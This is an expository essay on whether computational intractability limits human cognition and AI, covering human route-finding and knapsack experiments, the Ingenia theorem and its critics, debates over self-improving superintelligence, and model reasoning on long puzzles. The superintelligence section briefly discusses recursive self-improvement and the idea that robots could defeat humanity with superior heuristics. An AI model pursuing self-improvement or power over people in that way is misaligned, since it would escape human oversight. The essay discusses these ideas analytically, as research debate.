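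Van Rooij and colleagues reply that if an ideal calculation is intractable, a heuristic will give a different answer from it on infinitely many inputs. For each of those inputs, at most one of the two can correctly predict what people do. If people follow the heuristic, the theory should describe what the heuristic computes. This argument refutes the claim that people behave exactly like ideal reasoners, but not the idea that they use heuristics. Van Rooij and colleagues also accept that an intractable theory can be a useful working hypothesis until someone finds a better one.

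The defender can instead claim that people come close to the ideal answer, even if they often miss it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, argue that coming close is often intractable too. They consider the problem of finding the most probable explanation of some evidence, which many theories of perception, language and social understanding assume that people solve. For example, a doctor might know 30 diseases and how each one affects the chance of each symptom and of the other diseases. Given a patient's symptoms, the doctor must decide which combination of diseases is most probable.

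Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is guaranteed to be close to the highest. It is also NP-hard to find any combination whose probability meets a fixed threshold between 0 and 1, such as the 10% a doctor might settle for. Van Rooij and colleagues add that an approximate answer might resemble the best answer in its details, or have a good chance of being identical to it. For many theories in psychology, computer scientists have shown that these kinds of approximation are no easier.

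These results show that a theory doesn't become tractable just by saying that people approximate the ideal, though approximation does work for many problems. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed that a polynomial-time method can come within any chosen percentage of the shortest travelling salesman route on a flat map. If the distances come from an arbitrary table that need not match any map, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a route within a thousand times the shortest, unless all NP-hard problems have fast solutions. Whether people could be approximating an ideal therefore has to be settled separately for each problem.

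Kwisthout and colleagues agree that brains probably use many quick, inexact methods. They also know that programs for finding probable explanations often work well in practice. They say these programs succeed on inputs with a helpful structure. For example, the doctor's problem is tractable, even when the answer must be exact, if the network of influences between diseases and symptoms is enough like a branching tree. Van Rooij and colleagues make a similar point about Chater and Oaksford's bird. A bird can fly in normal winds but not in a violent storm, so an explanation of how it flies has to cover the weather as well as its wings.

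Another suggestion is that evolution did the difficult computation in advance. It can't have stored an answer to every possible input, because people understand sentences and recognise combinations of objects that none of their ancestors encountered. It might instead have given people good heuristics, as some versions of resource-rational analysis assume. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) argues that this moves the problem from the mind to evolution, which would have to find good heuristics among an enormous number of possible ones. The argument is weaker if the heuristics only had to be better than those of competing organisms, which is all that natural selection requires.

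### Whether the worst case matters

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case as problems grow, so it may have little to do with problems of the size people usually face. A method that takes 2^n steps is quicker than one that takes n^5 steps for every problem size n from 2 to 22. Someone deciding in which order to do five errands has only 120 possible orders to consider, and it hardly matters that the number grows quickly for longer lists.

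Szymanik and Verbrugge reply that there is no fixed limit on the size of the problems people can attempt. They compare the assumption of unlimited size to the point masses in Newton's physics, which don't exist but make the theory simpler and still give good predictions. Linguists similarly assume that sentences can be any length, although every actual sentence is finite and most are short. Szymanik and Verbrugge add that people in experiments often don't know how large a problem will be, and seem to develop strategies that would work for problems of any size.

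This defence works well for vision and language, where the inputs are large and people cope with new ones all the time. It is less convincing for errands, since a person who could plan five errands perfectly and fifty badly would not need a general method. The thesis is strongest against theories that claim to cover large and unrestricted inputs. If a theory says that people find the best answer only in small or well-structured cases, a proof that the general problem is NP-hard does not count against it.

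### People on small maps

The travelling-salesman problem has been popular with psychologists because it is easy to explain and extremely hard to solve by brute force. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999) calculate in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving* that a computer examining a thousand routes a second would need 1.9 million years to check every route through 20 points.

In 1996, James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked people to draw the shortest route they could through 10 or 20 dots. Ormerod and Chronicle report that even the worst human routes were less than 1% longer than the estimated shortest one. Of three standard computer heuristics, always going to the nearest unvisited dot gave routes 7.3% too long at best, and the other two gave routes 2.2% and 2.1% too long. In a later experiment, other people worked on the same maps but couldn't undo a line. Their routes were on average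 2.7% too long for 10 dots and 8.2% for 20, so "near-optimal" may overstate what people usually achieve.

MacGregor and Ormerod also varied the number of dots inside the outer boundary, the parameter that makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable. People disagreed more about the route when there were more inner dots, with a correlation of 0.93 on the small maps and 0.79 on the large ones. We would expect this if people, like Deineko's method, rely on the boundary. But the researchers made the maps by starting with a circle and moving dots inwards, so the maps with the fewest inner dots also looked most like circles.

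Ormerod and Chronicle therefore tested whether people simply draw the best-looking shape. They showed 24 students various routes through the same 10-dot maps and asked them to rate how good a figure each one made. Ratings fell steadily as the routes got longer. They also describe an earlier study by the psychologist N. I. Polivanova, in which people found better routes when they saw the points than when they read the distances between them in a table. Human success at this problem seems to depend heavily on vision, so we should not expect the same success at NP-hard problems that people can't see.

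Larger maps make it easier to see how people approach the problem. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) gave 40 people one map of each size from 10 to 120 dots, in steps of ten. They chose maps typical of random ones, set no time limit and let people change their routes. On maps of more than 70 dots, people's routes were about 11% longer than the estimated shortest route.

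The time people took rose almost linearly, by about 1.7 seconds per dot. To separate thinking from drawing, Dry and colleagues had five other people trace finished routes and subtracted the time this took. The remaining time also rose nearly linearly. A quadratic curve fitted both sets of times much worse. People spent about three and a half minutes on 120 dots. The number of possible routes through 120 dots has 197 digits, so people clearly weren't searching a substantial share of them. They were using a fast method that gives good routes but usually misses the best one, as the tractable cognition thesis predicts.

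### Packing a knapsack

Economists and psychologists have also studied the knapsack problem, in which a person has to choose the items with the greatest total value that stay within a weight limit. It is NP-hard, and people solving it don't have a picture to help them, as they do with the map in the travelling salesman problem.

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave people instances with 10 to 12 items. According to *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, a computer added up the values and weights, so participants didn't have to do any arithmetic. They had five minutes for each instance and earned more the closer they came to the best value. Only a minority found the best selection. Those who did often found it quickly but apparently didn't realise that they had. In this problem, even someone who has the best selection can't easily tell that there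 is no better one.

People did worse on instances that are harder for computers. A common measure of hardness, Sahni-k, is the number of items that must already be in the knapsack for the greedy algorithm to complete the best selection. The greedy algorithm adds items in order of value per kilogram until no more fit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth $30, and two others weigh 5 kg each and are worth $24 and $23. The algorithm takes the $30 item first, because it has the highest value per kilogram, and then has no room for either of the others. The best selection is the two lighter items, worth $47 together. The algorithm finds it if the $24 item is put in first, so this instance has a Sahni-k of 1.

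*Not so smart?* (2023) reports an experiment in which people attempted eight instances with Sahni-k from 0 to 4, with four minutes for each. They solved 50.3% correctly overall and did worse on those with higher Sahni-k. Drugs that people take to improve their concentration made participants try harder but search less well, and the extra persistence didn't make up for the worse search.

Sahni-k depends on one particular method. A more general measure uses the yes-or-no form of the problem, in which a person decides whether any selection that fits is worth at least a target amount. Suppose the items are worth $400 in total. If the target is $20, almost any selection reaches it, and if the target is $395, the answer is very probably no. The hardest instances usually have targets in between, where yes and no are both plausible. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*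 (2024), 20 people answered such questions and got 78% right on average. Individual scores ranged from 48%, about what guessing would give, to 95%.

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested general measures of computational hardness on three tasks: the knapsack problem, the travelling-salesman problem and the consistency of logical formulas. In all three, the measures predicted how long people spent and how often they were right. This is better evidence than a result from one puzzle, because it suggests that the amount of search a problem needs affects people whatever the problem is about. However, Murawski and Bossaerts found that people kept working on the knapsack problem well beyond the point where the effort was worthwhile.

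These instances were much too small to be intractable. Twelve items allow only 4,096 selections, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. A person checking one a second would need 68 minutes, far longer than the experiments allowed. People failed because they were slow and lost track of what they had tried. The experiments do show that people have no hidden ability that makes hard instances easy.

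Psychologists have found something similar in a task that involves no packing or routes. In 1961, Roger Shepard and colleagues had people learn six types of category defined by three yes-or-no features. Jacob Feldman later measured the length of the shortest logical description of each type, which was 1 for the easiest and 10 for the hardest. Szymanik and Verbrugge report that this measure explained half the variation in difficulty when Feldman tested 76 new categories. Finding the shortest description is intractable in general, so people could not do it for categories with many features. They may do it, or something close to it, when there are only three.

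### What this means for comparing people with machines

Evidence suggests that people can't solve NP-hard problems in general. On large maps, they settle for routes about 10% longer than the shortest, and in knapsack problems with a dozen items, they miss the best selection. A machine's failure to find exact answers to ever larger puzzles therefore doesn't show that it lacks an ability people have.

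Tractability applies to both because, if the Cobham–Edmonds thesis is right, it depends very little on what is doing the computing. Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly extend van Rooij's thesis to AI. Stenseke does the same for ethics and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, since most ethical theories set problems that are intractable if one insists on the best answer. People can't meet that standard either, so it gives no reason to prefer a human decision to a machine's. (The claim that building a human-like AI is itself intractable is a separate one, because it is about the work of making such a system.)

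Even if people and machines share the same computational limit, their abilities can differ enormously. The program Concorde found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, even though the travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard. A much faster machine can also handle fixed-parameter problems with a somewhat larger k, which may be enough for every case a person will meet. People would have an advantage only where they used structure that the machine missed, as they seem to do when they see a good route in a pattern of dots. To find such an advantage, a researcher has to give people and machines the same instances and judge them by the same standard. It isn't fair to compare a machine asked for the best route through 120 cities with people who only had to find a good one.

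## Whether complexity theory rules out human-level or superhuman machines

Intractability limits people as well as machines, so it can't by itself keep machines below the human level. Some researchers still use it to argue that nobody could train a machine to think like a person, because the training would take an impossible amount of time. Others accept that machines may overtake people but expect superintelligence to achieve little, since even a vastly faster machine could solve hard problems with only a few more items than before.

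### Learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the argument about training in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of what people do. For the sake of argument, they accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program with the right behaviour exists. They also give Ingenia much better conditions than real engineers have. The data contain no errors or irrelevant details, and Ingenia can collect more examples at any time and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

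Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and a situation takes up at most n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. The examples come from a probability distribution, D. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given length K, for which

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

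The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random choice would be human-like. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, it is 1%. The program only has to beat this by a margin, ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With a margin of 1/n² and situations of 100 bits, a program that is right 1.01% of the time is good enough. Ingenia's chance of finding such a program may also be small, within the same kind of limit. Van Rooij and her co-authors call this problem AI-by-Learning.

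### The Ingenia theorem

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a purely computational problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives n-bit inputs, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and a maximum program length, k. The solver must decide which of two cases holds, knowing that one of them does: either an efficient program of length at most k predicts every answer, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

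These cases are very different, but it is very hard to tell them apart. For example, suppose each answer is one bit of an encrypted version of the input, and the encryption depends on a secret 128-bit key. A short program that contains the key predicts every answer. To anyone without the key, the answers look like coin tosses, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys to try. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems.

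The proof of the Ingenia theorem is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M as if they were human behaviour. The inputs become the situations, the answers become the behaviours, and K is equal to k.
3. M produces a program. Test this program on new samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the best program. If M succeeds only once in 100 attempts, 500 attempts will include a success more than 99% of the time.
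5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that there is none.

If a perfect program exists, M will eventually find a program that beats chance, because that is what solving AI-by-Learning means. If no short program beats chance, M can't produce one. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M can't exist.

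### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys". A decoy can impress people and even fool them into thinking it is conscious, but the researchers expect it to be wrong in exponentially many situations. They advise anyone who finds an AI very human-like to test it more critically.

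Van Rooij and her co-authors also rule out building a mind one piece at a time. If engineers could quickly model language, vision and reasoning separately, and quickly fit the models together, they would have a fast way to model the whole mind, which the theorem excludes. The researchers say the same holds for any single capacity that works across an unlimited range of situations, as language does.

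Their main target is the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice must have a fast method guaranteed to find its target, and the theorem shows that no such method exists. In a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest put the conclusion more vividly, saying that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

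### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the theorem is not about human behaviour. He points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that D has two meanings. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of things people do. In the proof, M has to handle whatever samples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and these need not resemble anything people do. A method could learn very well from human behaviour, and so give Ingenia everything she wanted, but fail completely on encrypted strings. The proof does not exclude such a method.

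To show how much this matters, Guerzhoy applies the same proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace human behaviour with the photographs' labels, every step stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to label them. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. It is just conceivable that labelling ImageNet is intractable and engineers managed it anyway, so Guerzhoy adds the simpler task of distinguishing images with an average brightness below 128 from those with an average above it, on a scale from 0 to 255. This is certainly easy to learn, yet the same substitution would "prove" it intractable.

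Human behaviour is not arbitrary. People playing chess nearly always make legal moves, and people talking rarely produce random strings of letters. Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and her co-authors attach importance to one restriction they do place on D, that a computer must be able to sample from it in polynomial time. But a computer can generate meaningless strings very quickly, so this restriction doesn't limit D to anything like human behaviour.

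Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because logic puzzles in general are. Deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if each condition involves at most two elementary statements. To prove that a particular puzzle is hard, one has to examine that puzzle. Similarly, a proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

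Someone might defend the theorem by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes encrypting messages by hand with a secret key, and no machine could learn to predict the result. Guerzhoy answers that this is an unnatural thing to ask of a learner, and that the problem may become much easier if the data include the person's working or a computer program for the same algorithm. A simpler answer is that Ingenia's program only has to beat chance on average over all situations, so it could fail at every encrypted message, as another person would, and still do very well on everything else.

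Guerzhoy also points out that a learner's performance depends on whether its inductive bias suits the task, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. Convolutional networks, the type that first did well on ImageNet, are designed to detect small patterns anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. Nobody knows whether engineers will find an equally suitable bias for all of human behaviour. A proof that they can't would have to show that no bias would work, which the Ingenia theorem does not address.

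Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without discussing these objections. They allow that AI systems may predict what people do on "well-circumscribed tasks", and say that the theorem concerns performance across all domains. This distinction does not explain why ImageNet is different, because the proof never uses the breadth of human thought. Its situations are strings of bits and its behaviours can be a single 0 or 1, so it applies equally to narrow and broad tasks, and if it fails for ImageNet, it fails for people for the same reason.

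### What the theorem does show

The Ingenia theorem shows that no fast method can learn every rule that a short, efficient program could follow, even well enough to do slightly better than chance. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have long known of rules that are easy to follow but hard to learn. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language research, qualifies the result in its report on a talk by van Rooij: learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network's design.

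Van Rooij and colleagues also say their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, because they made Ingenia's task so easy. They did make it easier by supplying perfect data and setting a very low standard, but they made it harder by requiring a method that works for any D. We don't know which change matters more, so we can't say whether the real problem is harder or easier than the one in the theorem.

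Language models suggest that it is much easier. We can treat the text so far as a situation and the next token as a behaviour. If a person might plausibly continue with any of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random choice would be plausible 1% of the time. Language models do far better than that. Van Rooij and her co-authors nonetheless conclude that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem. They could reply that text is only a small part of what people do, which is true, but the theorem gives no reason why text should be learnable and the rest should not. They could also reply that the standard has to hold as situations grow without limit, but then no test on situations of a particular size could show that a system met it, and people only face situations of limited size.

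The theorem also covers only one way of making an intelligent machine. Ingenia works only from samples of behaviour, so an engineer who copied the structure of a brain in detail would be solving a different problem. A machine also doesn't have to behave like a person to be as capable as one. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it would be a poor model of a human player because it plays too well. If a program proved theorems or designed drugs better than any person, it could still be called superhuman at those tasks, even if its behaviour differed from a person's.

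Part of van Rooij's criticism still stands because it doesn't depend on the theorem. Radboud University, where she works, reports that she and Guest draw a comparison with tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides. Similarly, a system that predicted everything people do might explain nothing about how they think. Guerzhoy also agrees with van Rooij and her co-authors that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. But that doesn't prove it is impossible, and engineers have built many things without a guarantee of success.

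### What a thousand times the speed can buy

The argument that superintelligence would achieve little starts from a simple calculation. Suppose a machine can just manage a problem with n items in an hour, and we replace it with one that is a thousand times faster. If the problem takes 2^n steps, the new machine can manage m items, where

2^m = 1,000 × 2^n, so m = n + log₂ 1,000 ≈ n + 10.

The faster machine handles about ten more items, however many the old one could handle. If the problem takes n² steps, then m² = 1,000 × n², so m is about 32 times n. The table shows the effect of the speedup on a machine that can handle at most 50 items.

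| Steps required | A thousand times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n² | about 1,580 items | 50,000 items |
| n³ | 500 items | 5,000 items |
| 1.1^n | about 122 items | about 195 items |
| 2^n | about 60 items | about 70 items |
| n! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) | 51 items | 53 items |

The row for 1.1^n shows that the number of items a machine can handle depends heavily on the method. The steps still grow exponentially, but a machine with enough time for 50 items at 2^n steps could handle about 363 at 1.1^n steps. A better method can therefore help far more than a faster machine. For example, a method published in 1962 by Richard Bellman and by Michael Held and Richard Karp finds the shortest route through n cities in about n² × 2^n steps. For 20 cities, that is about 420 million steps, far fewer than the 6 × 10^16 possible routes.

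### Walsh and Yampolskiy

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) used this kind of calculation to argue against a technological singularity, by which he meant a machine that redesigns itself and becomes exponentially more intelligent. He did not doubt that machines would surpass people, and he expected it to happen in 30 or 40 years. But he claimed that no runaway growth would follow, and computational complexity was one of his six reasons.

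Walsh writes, "Even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity." If computers double in speed every two years, then after twenty years they are about a thousand times faster, but on a problem that takes 2^n steps they can handle only ten more items in the same time. Exponential growth in speed therefore produces only steady growth in the size of problem they can solve. On problems that take n! steps, the gains get smaller and smaller, and no increase in speed can overcome undecidable problems, which no method can solve in every case. Walsh acknowledges that much of this concerns the worst case and that AI researchers routinely use heuristics to get around it, but he argues that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem well, or even approximately.

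Walsh is right that some problems resist approximation, such as the travelling-salesman problem with arbitrary distances. But he doesn't show that a machine would have to solve such problems to become much more intelligent than people, or to improve its own design. Without that step, he can conclude only that there will be some things a superintelligence can't do.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Roman Yampolskiy (2017) argues against Walsh that a system doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He was also answering his own earlier view, which used complexity much as Walsh did. He had written that some problems would always remain only approximately solvable, and that any improvement on them would come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

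That reply is good. His earlier remark about hardware was also mistaken, because a more intelligent designer could find a better method, as Bellman, Held and Karp did. His other reply, that machines could avoid the limits by switching to quantum computers or hypercomputers, is much weaker. Nobody has found a fast quantum method for NP-hard problems, and nobody knows how to build a hypercomputer, a hypothetical device that computes what no Turing machine can.

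The two also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh gives the example of a machine whose improvements are each half the size of the one before, so its intelligence will never more than double, however many times it improves itself. Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms also shrink but whose total grows without limit. The total grows slowly, though, and takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. Both examples are mathematically sound, but neither shows how quickly a real machine's improvements would shrink.

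### A machine that designs its successor

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, illustrated this with numbers. Suppose the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and a team with an intelligence of 1 has built an AI with an intelligence of 2 that works twice as fast as the team. In the time the team would need to design a mind of intelligence 1, the AI could design one of only about 1.4 (the square root of 2). That is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence, and Naam concludes that there would be no runaway growth in intelligence.

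The independent writer Gwern Branwen quotes this calculation in his essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* and finds it hard to make sense of, because the AI could produce an equally intelligent mind by copying itself. The result also depends on the fixed time limit. If the AI worked five times as long, it would do ten units of work and could design a mind of intelligence 3.2. On Naam's assumption, then, progress would slow but never stop. If the work grew as 2^n instead of n², progress would slow far more sharply.

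Naam's calculation is still a fair objection to the claim that self-improvement must accelerate. But whether it accelerates depends on how the work of designing a better AI grows with intelligence, which nobody has measured, and on the scale used for intelligence. Walsh himself remarks that growth that is exponential on one scale is steady on another. We can't use the difficulty of the travelling-salesman problem to determine how hard it is to design a better AI.

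### Good answers to hard problems

Branwen reconstructs the general argument as a chain of premises, each of which he thinks is doubtful or false. The premises are that most tasks that require intelligence are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small cases; that the best agent will solve only slightly larger cases than the others and receive only slightly larger rewards for doing so; and that small rewards will have small consequences in the long run.

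The first is false if the agent can accept an answer that is nearly right. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. People's routes through more than 70 dots were about 11% longer than the shortest. Computers do much better than people on this problem even though it is NP-hard for both.

An agent may also meet mostly easy cases. Branwen cites tests of programs that check whether logical conditions can all be true, the kind of problem on which Cherniak's imaginary computer failed with 138 beliefs. One program solved a planning problem with 926,857 elementary statements and 11.3 million conditions because it could use the structure that planning problems have. But an opponent can choose hard cases. For instance, the sorting method Quicksort is usually very fast, but an attacker who knows how a website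 uses it may be able to send the data that Quicksort sorts slowest.

Naam gives protein folding as an example of an exponentially hard problem. Simulating every atom of a protein as it folds takes enormous computation. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 instead learned from proteins whose shapes were already known, and by 2020 it could predict many others about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. Natural proteins are special cases, because evolution favours those that fold reliably. Naam was right that the general problem is hard, but biologists rarely need to solve it. Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia theorem rests on the same distinction between a general problem and its special cases.

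The former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold draws a different conclusion from complexity, that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". Branwen points out that Myhrvold undermines this claim by mentioning that computers play chess and Go better than people. Generalized to boards of any size, Go belongs to a class of problems that may be even harder than NP-hard ones. This difficulty didn't protect human players, because they couldn't solve the general problem either. Branwen quotes Aaronson's similar point that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-hard problems quickly, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than ours.

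### Small advantages

Branwen argues that a machine only slightly better than people could still have large consequences. He compares Magnus Carlsen's best chess rating, 2882, with the program Komodo's 2016 rating of about 3358. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 points per game. If it won 94% of its games, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

This example only partly supports Branwen's argument. Strong players often draw, so an expected score isn't the same as a chance of winning, and a 476-point gap isn't a small advantage. But the principle holds for smaller gaps if there are enough games. Someone who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins 59% of five-game matches, 84% of 101-game matches and more than 99.9% of 1,001-game matches.

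In business, too, a small improvement can be worth a lot. Suppose a delivery company spends $97 for every $100 it takes in. If it cut its costs by 1%, its profit would rise by about a third, from $3 to almost $4. Branwen's point is weaker for work that is not competitive. A drug that works slightly better than another can take most of the market, but it helps patients only slightly more.

Branwen also compares animal brains. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. He thinks each additional neuron brings less benefit than the last, since a cat isn't ten times as good at planning as a mouse, yet people have transformed the planet. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with enormous consequences. The comparison doesn't show that more neurons caused all of those consequences, because people owe much of their power to language and accumulated culture.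 Machines might similarly gain power from their numbers, since millions of copies of a human-level program could change the economy even if none of them could solve a larger puzzle than a person can.

### Where complexity still matters

Branwen concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". The post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the equally sweeping claim that the theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people, because most of its results concern fully general methods and problems that grow without limit.

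Encryption is a counterexample because it relies on problems that are hard in typical cases. A machine a million times faster would gain only about 20 bits against a 128-bit key, which leaves more than 10^32 possibilities. Branwen answers that a superintelligence might get round encryption without breaking it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that America's National Security Agency often did this by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables or obtaining keys through the courts. But spies use such methods because breaking a good cipher is so hard, and some problems have no such workaround. For example, someone who wants to know whether a mathematical statement has a short proof may have to search for one.

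A commenter in *Complexity no bar to AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, takes the more moderate position that complexity is a decent guide to how hard a task will be, especially if we consider approximate answers to typical cases instead of exact answers to the worst cases. By this standard, sorting a list is easy and simulating a quantum system is hard, for a person or for any conventional computer. This seems right, and it means we have to assess each kind of task separately.

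### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Measurements of recent language models count against the simplest form of the argument from exponential growth. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. If each additional hour of work multiplied the computation required by a fixed factor, exponential growth in computing power would have added a fixed number of minutes to the length each year. Instead, the length grew exponentially. The measurements don't show whether this will continue, and they leave out most kinds of work.

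They also do not refute the Ingenia theorem, because METR measures whether a model finishes a task, not whether it works as a person would. But van Rooij and colleagues also made the broader prediction that the performance of these systems could not scale up, and the growth in task length is evidence against that.

Skilled people can finish all of METR's tasks, so a practical amount of computation must be enough to do these tasks, even if they are instances of an intractable general problem. The same is true of every job people now do. As the commenter on LessWrong says, if complexity ruled out general intelligence, we wouldn't have it. Complexity is more likely to hold machines back on problems that people have never been able to solve, where no human success shows that a practical method exists.

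## What a failure on a long problem shows about reasoning

Someone who gets a long multiplication wrong in their head usually still knows how to multiply. When a language model fails on a long problem, it is harder to tell whether it lost track partway through or lacked a sound method. Since 2025, researchers have debated this mainly using one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, but linguists dealt with a similar question about people sixty years earlier.

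### Competence and performance

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, what they say and understand under particular conditions. Tiredness, distraction and a small working memory affect performance without changing what the speaker knows.

The standard example is a sentence with other clauses nested inside it. Most English speakers understand "The nurse the doctor hired resigned." The same rule of grammar allows another clause about the doctor, which gives "The nurse the doctor the patient sued hired resigned." Nearly everyone gets lost, but with time and a pencil they can work out that the patient sued the doctor, the doctor hired the nurse, and the nurse resigned. Chomsky and George Miller argued in 1963 that such readers know the rule and run out of memory while applying it.

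This distinction is easy to misuse, because anyone can defend a theory by blaming every failure on performance. That explanation is convincing only if someone identifies the condition that caused the failure and shows that people do better when that condition changes.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected the distinction between competence and performance. Some image classifiers, for example, confidently label abstract patterns as objects such as school buses. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer that a pattern looks slightly like a bus without being one, so its error does not necessarily mean that it sees the pattern differently from people. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar forced choice, they usually preferred the machine's label to a random alternative.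 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that people also made more mistakes on photographs altered to fool classifiers when they saw them for less than a tenth of a second. Firestone recommended putting people and machines under the same restrictions, or giving each a version of the task that suits it, before concluding that they differ in competence.

### Nested sentences in people and models

Yair Lakretz and colleagues used nested sentences to compare people with language models. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", the verb "holds" must agree with "man", and "are" must agree with "keys". A researcher can stop the sentence before a verb and check whether the model gives the singular or the plural a higher probability. In 2022 the team reported that four transformers almost always chose the correct form of the inner verb when it was close to its noun, and did better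 than people had. With three more words in between, such as "near the cabinets", the models did worse than guessing, so they were making a systematic mistake, perhaps by matching the verb to the nearest noun. The researchers concluded that transformers were poor at using sentence structure.

Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had been given only the test sentences. He put a few simple examples before each sentence, which was much less help than the people had received. With these examples, large models did better than the people and handled deeper nesting than the people had attempted. When Lampinen reanalysed the human data, he found that people may at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

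A few examples are unlikely to teach a model how English nests clauses, but they can show it what the test requires. Lampinen's result is therefore good evidence that the earlier test underestimated large models' ability to handle nested clauses. It also shows that the human score depended on practice.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and several discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disc at a time, taking only the top disc from a peg, and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

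To move n discs, the solver first moves the top n − 1 to the middle peg, then moves the largest disc to the third peg, then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1.

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three discs, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The number of moves grows exponentially, but each one is easy to find with the right rule. On odd-numbered moves, the solver moves the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed cycle. On even-numbered moves, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. A solver who follows this rule never has to search or plan ahead, but does have to know where the discs are.

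*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. The researchers, who worked at Apple, wanted problems they could make longer without changing the rules. They also worried that models had seen the answers to standard mathematics tests during training. In one of the other puzzles, red and blue checkers have to swap sides on a line of squares. In another, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The last, Blocks World, involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

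"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without a long chain of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program replayed the moves, and a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

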